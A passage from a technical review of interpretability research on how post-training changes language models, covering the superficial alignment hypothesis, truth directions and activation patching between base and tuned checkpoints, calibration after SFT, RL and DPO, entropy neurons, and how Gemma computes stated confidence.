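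The increased attention to instruction words in tuned models fits this explanation. So does the finding that early neurons restore more than the attention heads, since changed states in earlier layers can alter where an unchanged head attends. If the explanation is correct, the middle and late layers depend on changes in earlier ones, so what post-training adds involves few components but spans more than one depth.

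No experiment has tested this explanation directly. Bigoulaeva and colleagues patched states only within each checkpoint, not between checkpoints. A direct test would take the base model's states at the end of the instruction and insert them at the same point in a run of the SFT model. If the SFT model then followed the instruction as well as it does with its own states, post-training would have improved only the processing that comes after those states.

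## View two: knowledge and truthfulness stay in place and only their use changes

Instruction vectors from post-trained models worked in base models partly because the base models could already do most of the tasks. The second view holds more generally that pretraining gives a model its knowledge and its way of representing what is true, and post-training changes how the model uses them. This view began as a hypothesis about behaviour.

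### The superficial alignment hypothesis

*LIMA* (2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model learns nearly all its knowledge and capabilities during pretraining, and alignment, the paper's word for post-training, teaches it which of the formats it has seen to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. The team therefore collected only 1,000 prompts with answers, some from question-and-answer forums and others written by hand. The prompts varied, but the answers all had the style of a helpful assistant.

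Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, call the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". They found that performance on mathematics, coding, instruction following and multi-step questions kept rising as a power law of the number of fine-tuning examples. Suitable post-training also made models much better at working with new knowledge.

*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. It isolated the superficial part of what a model learned in alignment, added only that part to the base model, and compared the result with the fully aligned model. The superficial part accounted for much of the difference between the base and aligned models, especially in safety and the avoidance of toxic text, but a clear gap remained in tasks such as mathematics.

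Part of the dispute is over definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that the hypothesis's original definition leaves "knowledge" and "capabilities" vague, and that its supporters argue from different facts: that adaptation needs few examples, that it needs changes to few parameters, or that prompting alone can achieve it. The paper proposes a definition from algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs the task.

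The hypothesis doesn't mention internal states, but it suggests what a comparison of checkpoints should find:

- Facts should matter at the same layers and token positions before and after post-training.
- The direction that separates true statements from false ones should stay the same.
- Given the same prompt, internal states from one checkpoint should work in the other, whichever is the donor, at least up to the layers that prepare the answer.

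The last prediction is the strictest, because two models can store a fact in the same place but in different forms. Testing the second prediction requires a truth direction.

### A direction for truth

Marks and Tegmark looked for one in the Llama 2 models, using statements so simple that the models almost certainly knew whether they were true. Some datasets each used a single template to place a city in a country ("The city of [city] is in [country]"), give the English meaning of a Spanish word, or compare the size of two numbers. Others added "not" to these statements or joined two of them with "and" or "or".

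Their patching map for the 13-billion-parameter model had three groups of influential sites. The first was over the name of the city and probably represents the city itself. The last was at the end of the prompt and encoded the answer, because feeding those states straight to the output produced words such as "true" and "TRUE". The middle group was over the final word of the statement and its full stop. Marks and Tegmark proposed that these states represent whether the whole statement is true, and took their truth direction from them.

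The direction could have been tracking how likely a text is rather than whether it is true, since the two often go together. For the plain Spanish statements, the correlation between truth and the probability that Llama 2 70B gave to the statement was 0.95. With "not" in the sentence, it was −0.89, since a model given "The city of Paris is not in" still rates France as the most likely country. Probes trained on likely and unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets where truth and probability do not go together, so the models must represent something about truth beyond plausibility.

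Marks and Tegmark found further support by steering the model. They derived directions from statements about cities and their negations, then applied them to statements about Spanish words. On their scale, 0 means no change, and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labels true ones, or labels true statements "FALSE" as confidently as it labels false ones. In the 13B model, the difference-of-means direction scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false. The logistic regression direction scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although logistic regression probes classified the Spanish statements about as well.

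Two problems remain. A direction computed from likely and unlikely text classifies truth poorly, yet it had steering effects of 0.70 and 0.54 in the same model, and Marks and Tegmark could not fully explain why. Also, all the statements are uncontroversial, so the tests can't distinguish what is true from what is commonly believed.

### Why negation needs a second direction

In the early layers of Llama 2 13B, the directions for statements and for their negations pointed in opposite ways. They were roughly at right angles around layer 12 and lined up in later layers.

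Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth Is Universal*, explain such results with two dimensions instead of one. As *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) summarises the account, truth has a representation common to affirmative and negated statements, but there is also a direction tied to polarity, meaning whether the sentence affirms or denies. Probes that learn only from affirmative statements therefore fail on negated ones. In simple form, the internal state of a statement is

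h = μ + τ·g + τ·p·q,

where μ is the overall mean, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector g is the general truth direction. The vector q also separates true from false, but "not" reverses it.

Now take the difference of means. For affirmative statements, it is 2(g + q). For negated statements, it is 2(g − q). If g and q are at right angles, the cosine similarity between the two differences is

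(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²) / (‖g‖² + ‖q‖²).

This is −1 if only q is present, 0 if q and g are equally long, and 1 if only g is present. If q dominates in early layers and g in late ones, the formula reproduces the sequence that Marks and Tegmark saw. It also explains why probes generalise better when they are trained on statements together with their opposites, because q then cancels out and leaves g.

"The truth direction" can therefore mean two things. A direction learned from affirmative statements alone is g + q, so it can stay nearly the same even if post-training changes both g and q.

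### The knowledge maps before and after post-training

Du and colleagues tested the second view most directly. Their main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, each as a base model, an SFT model and the developer's final Instruct model. Neither Meta nor Mistral released SFT checkpoints of this size, so they used SFT models that others had trained from the same base models. For Llama, this was the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint. Each Instruct model therefore shares a base model with the SFT model but was not trained from it.

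To find where a model uses a fact, Du and colleagues adapted Marks and Tegmark's patching procedure. They paired true and false statements that differ only in the subject, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Each prompt began with four labeled examples, two true and two false, and ended with the statement being tested and the words "This statement is:". They scored each site by the log-odds after the patch, log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")].

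To average the scores over many pairs, the researchers kept only statements whose tokens line up. For instance, city names had to be three tokens long and country names one token. For Llama, this left 25 pairs in the smallest set, which covers Spanish words, and 487 in the largest, which contains statements that one number is smaller than another.

The influential sites lay at the subject, the object and the last token of the prompt in both base and post-trained models. Across seven datasets, the correlation between the maps of base Llama and its Instruct version ranged from 0.981 to 0.998, and between those of base Llama and the SFT model from 0.979 to 0.998. One of the datasets came from the Tülu 3 training data, so the agreement extends to facts that post-training covered. A repeat with Llama 2 13B on three datasets gave correlations of 0.989 to 0.997.

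These correlations are less precise than they look. Before correlating two maps, Du and colleagues divided the range of scores into 20 equal bins, set every score in the lower ten to 0, and gave the upper ten the values 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The correlations therefore miss changes among the weaker sites. For example, if the scores in a map run from −10 to 10, a patch that moves the log-odds from −10 to −1 covers almost half the range but counts as zero, the same as a patch that does nothing.

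Shared zeros also raise the correlation. For example, two maps of 480 sites might both be zero except at the same 40 sites. In the first map, 20 of these sites have the value 0.5 and the other 20 have the value 1, and the second map swaps these values. Among the 40 sites, those that matter more in one model then matter less in the other, yet the correlation is still 0.78.

The observed correlations are well above that, so the strongest sites seem to coincide. But for statements with "smaller than", the maps for the base and Instruct versions of Llama differed by as much as 0.5, half the scale, at a single subject or object site. The correlation also doesn't reflect the size of the effects, because the formula scales each map to its own range. A base model that barely distinguishes true from false could therefore have the same map as a post-trained model that distinguishes them confidently.

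The one outright failure was on negated Spanish statements, where the correlation between base Mistral and its SFT version was −0.08. Du and colleagues attribute this to the poor performance of the SFT model, which gave "TRUE" an average probability of 78% for false statements. When a model would answer "TRUE" anyway, even useless patches appear to work. That is a fair reason to distrust this map, but post-training did change the model's behaviour on known facts in this case.

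### Exchanging the states

Similar maps show that facts matter in similar places, but the states there could still differ in content. To test this, Du and colleagues inserted states from the base model into the post-trained one, and vice versa. They then compared each resulting map with the one the receiving model produces from its own states.

They conclude that forward patching almost always works but reverse patching often fails. They argue that post-trained models can still use the old representations of knowledge but have also developed new ones that base models can't use well.

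The results by dataset suggest a narrower reading. For each dataset, the table gives Llama 3.1 8B's largest difference from the recipient's own map at any subject or object site, on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Statements | Base → SFT | Base → Instruct | SFT → base | Instruct → base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Facts from Tülu data | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Spanish words | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
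| "Larger than" | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| "Smaller than" | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cities, negated | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Spanish words, negated | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |

For cities and for the facts from the Tülu data, patching works about equally well in both directions. Reverse patching fails most for negated statements and comparisons. Plain Spanish words are in between, but that result is uncertain because there are only 25 pairs.

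The largest difference depends on a single site, so it can exaggerate the asymmetry between patching directions. Correlations over the whole map show much less asymmetry. For negated city statements, the correlation was 0.920 when base states were patched into the Instruct model (forward patching) and 0.916 in reverse. Forward patching was also less reliable in Mistral, where the largest difference for "larger than" reached 0.7.

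### The truth direction before and after post-training

Du and colleagues computed a truthfulness direction for each checkpoint as a difference of means of the model's internal states at the last token of the prompt. They chose the layer from the patching maps. The directions from the base, SFT and Instruct versions of Llama had high cosine similarity with one another.

They then tested whether a direction learned in the base model works in a post-trained one. For each of six datasets, they learned the direction from the other five and tested it on the one left out. This makes the test harder, because a direction that only picks up a quirk of city names won't help with chemical symbols.

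The steering measure differs slightly from that of Marks and Tegmark. Let D be the average of P(TRUE) − P(FALSE) over false statements, and D′ the same average after steering. The effect is

(D′ − D) / (1 − D),

so it reaches 1 only if the model becomes certain that every false statement is true. If D is −0.9 and steering raises it to 0.62, for instance, the effect is 1.52 / 1.9 = 0.8. An equivalent formula covers the change from true to false.

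The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, first with its own direction and then with the base model's.

| Statements | Probe accuracy, own / base direction | Steering effect, own / base direction |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% / 95.9% | 0.88 / 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% / 98.9% | 0.84 / 0.81 |
| Inventors' countries | 88.7% / 92.2% | 0.79 / 0.83 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% / 96.5% | 0.71 / 0.72 |
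| Chemical symbols | 96.2% / 95.1% | 0.73 / 0.77 |
| Scientific facts | 82.5% / 80.9% | 0.62 / 0.66 |

Accuracy changes by less than 4 percentage points and the steering effect by at most 0.04, and the base model's direction often does better. The differences are even smaller for the SFT model. In one example, adding or subtracting the base model's direction made both post-trained models deny that Paris is in France and affirm that it is in China, each with at least 94% probability. The steering results also held in Mistral and Llama 2 13B, and with directions up to ten times as strong.

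Probe transfer was less consistent in Llama 2 13B. On scientific facts, the base model's direction classified the Instruct model's states with 62.8% accuracy, compared with 79.0% for the Instruct model's own direction. The gap is about 90 of 561 statements, far too many for chance. The facts dataset is the most varied of the six and doesn't follow a template, so it is arguably the closest to ordinary text. Du and colleagues nevertheless treat the 13B results as confirming the main findings. On the same dataset, steering with the base model's direction worked as well as steering with the Instruct model's own, so the two tests give conflicting evidence about whether post-training preserved the direction.

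Comparing directions alone would also miss a change in the 8B results. On statements about cities, the base model's probe was 81% accurate on the base model's own states and 96% accurate on the Instruct model's. The direction is the same in both cases, so post-training must have changed the states, not just their readout. Either it separated true from false more clearly along the old direction, or it shifted all the states relative to the probe's threshold.

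#### What kind of truth the tests covered

The six datasets used to test truth transfer contain only affirmative statements, both in the main experiments and in the repeats with Mistral and Llama 2 13B. The knowledge maps included negated statements as well. In terms of the two-dimensional account, the transfer tests therefore compared g + q between checkpoints, never g alone.

An example with invented numbers shows how large a change this could miss. Suppose g and q are at right angles and both have length 1 in the base model, so that the affirmative direction is (1, 1) and the negated one is (1, −1). Post-training lengthens g to 1.3 and shortens q to 0.7. The affirmative direction becomes (1.3, 0.7), which has a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the old one, so a probe transferred between the checkpoints would lose little accuracy. But in the base model, the affirmative direction is useless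 for negated statements, because (1, 1) · (1, −1) = 0. In the post-trained model, the same product is (1.3, 0.7) · (1.3, −0.7) = 1.2, so the direction now works for them. Post-training would have made the model's representation of truth much more general, and tests on the six datasets would have detected almost no change. A later section covers what SFT actually does to negated statements.

The token position used to find the direction also matters. Marks and Tegmark used the full stop at the end of the statement because the last token of the prompt already encodes the answer. Du and colleagues used that last token. If the chosen layer is late enough, their direction partly separates states that are about to produce the word "TRUE" from states that are about to produce "FALSE". It would be unsurprising if a base model and its post-trained version agreed on that, since they share a vocabulary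 and most of the structure that produces words. Learning from five datasets and testing on a sixth doesn't remove the problem, because every prompt ends in the same choice between two words. Using other answer words, or the state at the full stop, would help to distinguish a direction for truthfulness from one for the answer word.

The four worked examples make the comparison fairer in one respect, because without them a base model may not treat the prompt as a task. But they also prompt both models to judge whether the last statement is true. Post-training might teach a model to judge statements without such prompting. The second view predicts this kind of change in use, but a test with worked examples in every prompt would not detect it.

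#### Refusal as a contrast

Du and colleagues made a similar comparison for the refusal of harmful requests. Unlike the truth direction, the refusal direction they found in base models had very low cosine similarity with those in post-trained models and transferred poorly to the Instruct models. The method can therefore detect a change, so the stability of the truth direction isn't simply an artifact of the method. The contrast isn't perfectly controlled, because only the refusal prompts used different templates for base and post-trained models.

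This doesn't fit well with the finding that safety is among the most superficial parts of alignment. Even if a simple adjustment can reproduce most of a behaviour, the model may not have represented that behaviour internally before. The adjustment may be small but new, as in the first view. Evidence that a behaviour is "superficial" in the original hypothesis's sense is therefore not necessarily evidence that it is unchanged inside the model, or vice versa.

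### What the failed reverse patches mean

The strict form of the second view is inconsistent with the reverse failures. If post-training changed only the readout, the states below it would be the same in both checkpoints, and it wouldn't matter which checkpoint they came from. Du and colleagues instead report that the post-trained model can use the base model's states, but the base model can't use all of the post-trained model's states.

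It is harder to say how much has changed, because the scaling of the maps may exaggerate the failures. Suppose the base model's own scores for negated statements run from −2 to 2, and a patch at the object reaches 1.5. On the 0-to-1 scale, this site gets 0.8. If the patched states instead come from a post-trained model that answers these statements much more confidently, a patch at the last token near the end of the network inserts that model's finished answer and might push the score to 8. The range then runs from −2 to 8, with a midpoint of 3. A score of 1.5 at the object is now below the midpoint, so the site gets 0. The table would show a difference of 0.8 even though the score at that site was the same.

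This would happen mainly in the reverse direction, and mainly for statements on which the post-trained model is much more confident than the base model. The unscaled scores can show whether it explains the results. If patches at the subject and object still move the base model's log-odds as far as its own states do, the failures come from the scaling rather than from a real difference between the two models' states.

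Even if they are different, that wouldn't necessarily mean post-training has created new representations of knowledge, because the negated and affirmative statements about cities draw on the same facts. A model that knows which country Chicago is in can judge both "Chicago is in Canada" and "Chicago is not in Canada". For the affirmative version, states from Llama's post-trained models work in the base model, so post-training probably left the stored fact unchanged. It more likely changed the step that combines the fact with "not" or "smaller than" to judge the statement.

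Comparing the two token positions could test this. The city comes before "not" in the sentence, so the state at the city can't reflect this sentence's negation, though it may reflect the negated examples earlier in the prompt. The country comes after "not", so the state there can reflect the sentence's negation. If the new step combines the fact with the negation, reverse patching should fail at the country and mostly succeed at the city. The summary figures pool the two positions, so they can't show whether this happens.

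On this reading, a weaker version of the second view still holds. Llama's base and post-trained models appear to draw on simple facts in much the same places and in forms that both can use, and a direction for affirmative truth carries over well in the 8B model. Du and colleagues suggest that researchers could correct an outdated fact in the base model, or build a truthfulness probe there, and transfer the result to the post-trained version. The evidence supports this more for plain statements than for negated ones.

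But "use" then can't mean just the last step, in which the model turns a finished representation into words. It would include work at the positions of the statement itself, before the model reaches the end of the prompt. Du and colleagues cite a related case, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee and colleagues, 2024), which studied how DPO makes a model less toxic. The vectors that promote toxic text remained after training, but the model learned to bypass them through offsets distributed over the network. This fits the second view, although no single layer contained the change.

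## View three: changes in confidence are spread over many layers

According to the third view, the distributed change that made the DPO model less toxic is typical of post-training. Much of the evidence for this view comes from research on confidence. Researchers use "confidence" for three different quantities, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

### Three quantities called confidence

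Token probability is the probability a model gives its answer. If the answer has several tokens, researchers multiply the tokens' probabilities, often with a correction for length. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that this is the only kind of confidence a language model has by construction.

Decodable correctness is an estimate of whether the model's answer is right, which a trained probe recovers from the model's internal states. The probe may succeed even if nothing in the model's output reflects the estimate.

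Stated confidence is a rating that the model writes when a prompt asks for one, such as "90" or "almost certain".

All three can differ for the same answer. A model might give "Canberra" a token probability of 0.97 and rate its own confidence at 80%, while a probe on its internal state predicts a 60% chance that the answer is right. Users normally see only the text, so stated confidence, hedges and refusals matter most to them.

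### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its answers with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time, and likewise for every other level. The usual measure of the failure to meet this standard is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and average the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |acc_b − conf_b|.

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, N is the total number of answers, acc_b is the share of answers in the bin that are correct, and conf_b is the average confidence of all answers in the bin.

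Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers with 90% confidence, of which four are right, and five with 60% confidence, of which two are right. It is overconfident by 0.1 in the first bin and 0.2 in the second, so the ECE is 0.5 · 0.1 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.15.

A second model also gets six of the ten right but gives every answer 60% confidence. Its ECE is 0, but its confidence does not help tell right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures how well confidence does this. With ties counted as half, it is 0.71 for the first model and 0.5, the level of chance, for the second.

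Another weakness of ECE for comparing checkpoints is that it falls when an overconfident model gets more answers right while its confidence stays the same. The value also depends on the choice of bins, so figures from different papers are hard to compare.

### What post-training does to calibration

Base models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and post-training tends to make their calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. On average, instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 points and expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Adding the chat template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and ECE by another 2.7. Most of the increase in ECE therefore comes from the changed weights, not the prompt format, though these models are also more confident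 in an answer when the prompt attributes it to them rather than to the user.

Developers rarely publish calibration results for their own models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked through the reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Olmo 3, and found none. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include calibration results.

To find out which training stage harms calibration, *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares the base Mistral 7B model with a version after SFT and a version after both SFT and DPO. The base and SFT models were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was significantly miscalibrated. The paper attributes the difference to the training objectives. SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, which is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies, but DPO's loss doesn't have this property.

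A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 70% of the time and answer B 30%, and nothing in the question distinguishes the two cases. The model gives A the probability p. Its expected loss in SFT is

−0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p),

which is smallest at p = 0.7. In RL with a reward of 1 for each right answer, the expected reward is

0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p,

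which keeps rising until p = 1. A model that maximises this reward always answers A with full confidence and is wrong 30% of the time.

*Know When You're Wrong* (Xie, Liu and Yao, 2026) makes a more general version of this argument and extends it to DPO. DPO's loss depends on how much training has raised the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. It doesn't measure whether the absolute probabilities are accurate, so training can keep pushing the preferred answer's probability towards 1.

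Their experiment supports the argument less well. They trained Qwen3 4B Instruct further with SFT, RL or DPO on the same data from seven benchmarks. For classification tasks, they measured confidence as the probability of the chosen label. For open questions, they used the probability the model gave to "Yes" when asked whether its answer was correct.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
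| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After more SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After more RL | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Xie and colleagues write in their abstract that RL and DPO degrade the reliability of confidence, but both lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. That roughly fits RL, where accuracy rose by 2.4 points and ECE fell by 2.8, but it leaves about a third of the fall in ECE under DPO unexplained. The starting model had already been through RL, so the experiment can't show what RL does to a calibrated model.

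The good result for SFT also needs qualifying, because the training data included questions that asked the model to judge its own answers. SFT therefore taught the model directly how often it was right on these benchmarks. Training of this kind is a promising way to repair miscalibrated models, but ordinary SFT on assistant answers doesn't include such questions.

*Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) reports that the quality of confidence scores can drop considerably from one pass through the training data to the next, which is a further reason for caution about SFT. The effect of SFT also depends on which confidence score is used. A score's quality is 0 if rejecting low-confidence answers helps no more than rejecting answers at random, and 1 if it helps as much as possible. On a reading-comprehension task, SFT raised the quality of average token probability as a confidence score from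 0.06 to 0.35, but lowered that of another score from 0.09 to −0.24.

In models that write out their reasoning, the ranking of training methods depends on when one measures confidence. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 7B Instruct on the same set of mathematics problems in three ways: SFT on a stronger model's solutions, RL, and on-policy distillation, in which the stronger model supplies a target for each token of the student's own solutions. Their confidence score is higher when the model puts more of its probability on a few possible next tokens.

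Before the reasoning began, the RL model's confidence was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.32. The SFT model scored 0.53 and the distilled model 0.64. After the reasoning, the order reversed. Li and colleagues had each model write many solutions per problem, kept the 10% with the highest confidence and took a majority vote among them. Compared with a vote among all solutions, this raised the RL model's average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8% but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%. The reversal is large, but the exact changes are uncertain because two of the four benchmarks have only 30 problems each.

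SFT tends to keep token probabilities calibrated, while training on preferences or rewards tends to make them overconfident. The evidence comes from few model lines, however, and the distinction doesn't cover every use of confidence. These experiments all measure outputs, so they don't show where in the network the change happens. To find out, researchers have looked at the parts that control how sharp the output distribution is.

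### Entropy neurons

If overconfidence had a compact source, the last layer would be an obvious place to look, because it contains "entropy neurons," which control the sharpness of the output distribution but barely affect the ranking of tokens. These neurons rely on the two steps that follow the last layer. The model rescales the internal state to a standard size, then compares it with one vector per vocabulary token to compute the logits.

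An entropy neuron adds a long vector to the state, in a direction that the token vectors hardly cover. This barely changes any logit directly, but it makes the state longer, so the rescaling shrinks everything else in it. The logits move closer together, and the distribution becomes flatter.

In a simplified example, a model's state has three numbers, (4, 3, 0), and its vocabulary has two tokens. The model divides the state by its length, 5, then multiplies the first two numbers by ten to get the logits, 8 and 6. The third number affects the logits only through the length. A difference of 2 between the logits gives the first token a probability of 88%. If an entropy neuron then adds 12 to the third number, the state's length becomes 13 and the logits shrink to 3.1 and 2.3. The first token's probability falls to 68%, but it is still the top choice.

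To find such neurons, researchers look for a large weight norm and a small, even effect on the vocabulary. If w is the vector that a neuron adds when active and u_t is the vector for token t, the second criterion is

LogitVar(w) = Var_t [ (u_t · w) / (‖u_t‖ ‖w‖) ].

This is the variance, over all tokens, of the cosine similarity between w and the token's vector. A low value means the neuron favours no token over the others. Du and colleagues took the quarter of the last layer's neurons with the largest norms and picked the ten with the lowest variance.

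They did this for base and post-trained models and compared the lists. Base Llama 3.1 8B shares all ten neurons with its SFT version and eight with its Instruct version. Base Mistral 7B shares eight with its SFT version and nine with its Instruct version, and base Llama 2 7B shares nine with its chat version. The ratio of norm to log variance also barely changed in the shared neurons. Du and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons cannot explain why base and post-trained models differ in confidence.

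The overlap doesn't establish this. Both selection criteria depend only on weights, and post-training changes most weights very little, so neurons that stand out before it will mostly still stand out afterwards. But how active a neuron is on a given prompt also depends on the state it receives from earlier layers. In the example above, if post-training changed an earlier layer so that the neuron added 6 instead of 12, the top token's probability would be 78% instead of 68%, even though the neuron's own weights hadn't changed.

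Entropy neurons respond to earlier layers in this way. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) studied GPT-2 Small on repeated text, where certain attention heads find the earlier passage and help copy it. Disabling three of these heads substantially reduced the activity of one of the strongest entropy neurons.

A proper test of Du and colleagues' conclusion would be to disable the shared entropy neurons in both checkpoints and measure whether the gap in confidence shrinks. Other researchers have disabled entropy neurons within single models. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) reports that disabling them made several models more likely to copy an answer from the prompt instead of relying on what they had learned in training. In Phi-1.5, the total effect on the source of answers was in the top 1% of the effects of 100 random sets of neurons. Entropy neurons can therefore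 influence which answer a model gives, at least when it has two competing answers.

*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) removed the final rescaling and similar steps from GPT-2 models, which disables the mechanism, and found that the resulting models were overconfident. The researchers then tried to reproduce this in an ordinary GPT-2 Small by disabling its top three entropy neurons. The two models' distributions were equally sharp, but their prediction losses still differed by about 2%. These neurons evidently account for only part of how GPT-2 regulates confidence.

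### A correction phase in the upper layers

In *Calibration Across Layers*, Joshi, Ahmad and Modi (2025) looked for the rest in the layers below. They used the logit lens, which converts the internal state after each layer into logits as if no further layers followed. This gives an answer, a confidence and an ECE for every layer.

The main experiments used Phi-2, a small 32-layer model from Microsoft, on MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. On the humanities questions, accuracy stayed near the chance level of 25% in the lower layers, began to rise at layer 22 and levelled off around layer 26. ECE kept rising until about layer 28, then fell over the last few layers while accuracy hardly changed. Joshi and colleagues call this last stretch a confidence correction phase. They saw similar curves in Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B.

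They then looked for a direction behind the correction. If A_i is the internal state after layer i, the step that layer i takes, scaled to length 1, is

c_i = (A_i − A_{i−1}) / ‖A_i − A_{i−1}‖.

The calibration direction is the average of c₂₉, c₃₀ and c₃₁. Adding a small multiple of it to the internal state lowered ECE without reducing accuracy. A direction computed from the humanities questions also worked on other MMLU subjects and on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions.

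The direction doesn't coincide with the part of the state where entropy neurons write, which has almost no direct effect on the logits. Joshi and colleagues also removed the smallest 5%, 10% or 15% of the components of the matrix that produces the logits. Accuracy stayed about the same, while calibration sometimes improved and sometimes worsened. They conclude that calibration is shaped throughout the network, not only at its end.

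This conclusion goes further than the evidence. In Phi-2 the correction happens in about the last four of 32 layers, which is more than one layer but still a small part of the network. The ECE at layer 28 also describes a distribution the model never outputs. The vectors that produce the logits fit the final state, so some of the apparent overconfidence may come from applying them at an earlier layer.

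The steering result is also ambiguous, because any push that flattens an overconfident distribution will lower ECE, whether or not the model normally regulates confidence along that direction. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that the direction found in Phi-2 did not carry over to Mistral or Llama 2. They add that the correction phase is clearest on knowledge questions. On reasoning tasks, accuracy rises gradually through the layers, so it is hard to separate better calibration from better answers.

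"Distributed" can also mean spread over many neurons within one layer. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026) present evidence of this in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*. They broke down internal states into thousands of sparse features and tested 300 promising ones. Removing each one separately changed ECE by about 0.01 percentage points on average. A probe that combined information from the whole state corrected the model's answer probabilities well enough to halve ECE on average.

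The information was spread widely across the state, yet the probe needed only one layer. In DeepSeek 7B Chat, the best layers were the middle ones, 17 to 21, and combining three to five layers brought no meaningful improvement. The method adjusts the output probabilities from outside the model, so it shows that the information can be decoded, but not that the model uses it.

### How Gemma produces a stated rating

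The strongest evidence for a compact site comes from stated confidence. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* traces how Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, rates its answers to trivia questions. The prompt contains a question and the model's earlier answer, followed by instructions for choosing a confidence class. The two positions that mattered were the newline directly after the answer and the colon at the end of the prompt, just before the model writes its rating.

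The newline comes before the request for a rating, and information flows only forwards, so the model's state at the newline cannot reflect the request. If changing this state changes the rating, the model must have assessed its answer before the request. Alternatively, the model may compute its confidence only at the colon, by attending to the question and answer.

The researchers ran four main experiments.

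1. For steering, they computed directions that separate high-confidence from low-confidence trials and added them at one position and layer. At the newline, this moved the ratings up or down most strongly in layers 21 to 25. At the colon, the effect peaked in layers 30 to 35. The token after the newline served as a control, and steering there did nothing.
2. For patching, they replaced the answer's tokens with an average over other trials, which reduced the rating to the lowest class. They then restored the original state at a single position and layer. At the newline, this recovered part of the original confidence, most of it at layer 25. At the colon, it recovered nearly all, but only in later layers.
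3. For ablation, they replaced the state at one position with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials. At either position, this partly disrupted the ratings.
4. For the swap, they inserted the newline state from a different question. A state from a low-confidence trial lowered a high rating, and one from a high-confidence trial raised a low rating. The effect peaked around layer 26.

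The swap is the most informative of the four. A state from another trial might change the rating simply because it contains information about a different question. To control for this, the researchers also swapped states between trials with the same confidence, and these swaps had much less effect. The newline state must therefore contain information about confidence that affects the rating even when the question and answer are different. The near-complete recovery at the colon is less informative, because a late state at the last position already contains most of the finished output.

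#### Why recovery is only partial

Restoring the newline state at layer 25 repairs one position at one layer. The corrupted answer is still in the prompt, and the newline's later layers can draw on it again. The tokens between the newline and the colon, more than a hundred in the main prompt, can also draw on it.

These tokens seem to matter. When the researchers prevented the colon from attending to the newline in the main prompt, the rating did not change, presumably because the information reached the colon through the tokens in between. With a shorter prompt that asked for a number from 0 to 9, blocking the same connection changed about 21% of ratings, compared with 10% for a control connection, and the effect peaked in layers 30 to 36. Preventing the newline from attending to the answer had a similar effect in layers 22 to 28. Preventing the colon from attending directly to the question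 and answer changed no more ratings than the control.

The ablation fits this account. Erasing the newline's state disturbs the confidence rating but doesn't destroy it, so other routes evidently carry some of the same information. The paper describes retrieval from the newline as the dominant mechanism but not the only one. In Magistral Small, a model that reasons at length before answering, ablating the newline had no clear effect, probably because the reasoning text also contained copies of the confidence information.

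The evidence for a compact site is therefore strong for token position but weaker for layer depth. A confidence rating depends heavily on one token, but the model forms, stores and retrieves the rating over a range of layers, from about 21 to 36.

#### A separate computation from token probability

The rating is also only weakly related to token probability. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, whereas the newline state at layer 40 explained 38%. Steering, patching and ablation at the position that generates the answer's first token had no effect on the rating. Findings about entropy neurons or Phi-2's correction phase concern token probabilities, so they help little in explaining how a model rates its answer.

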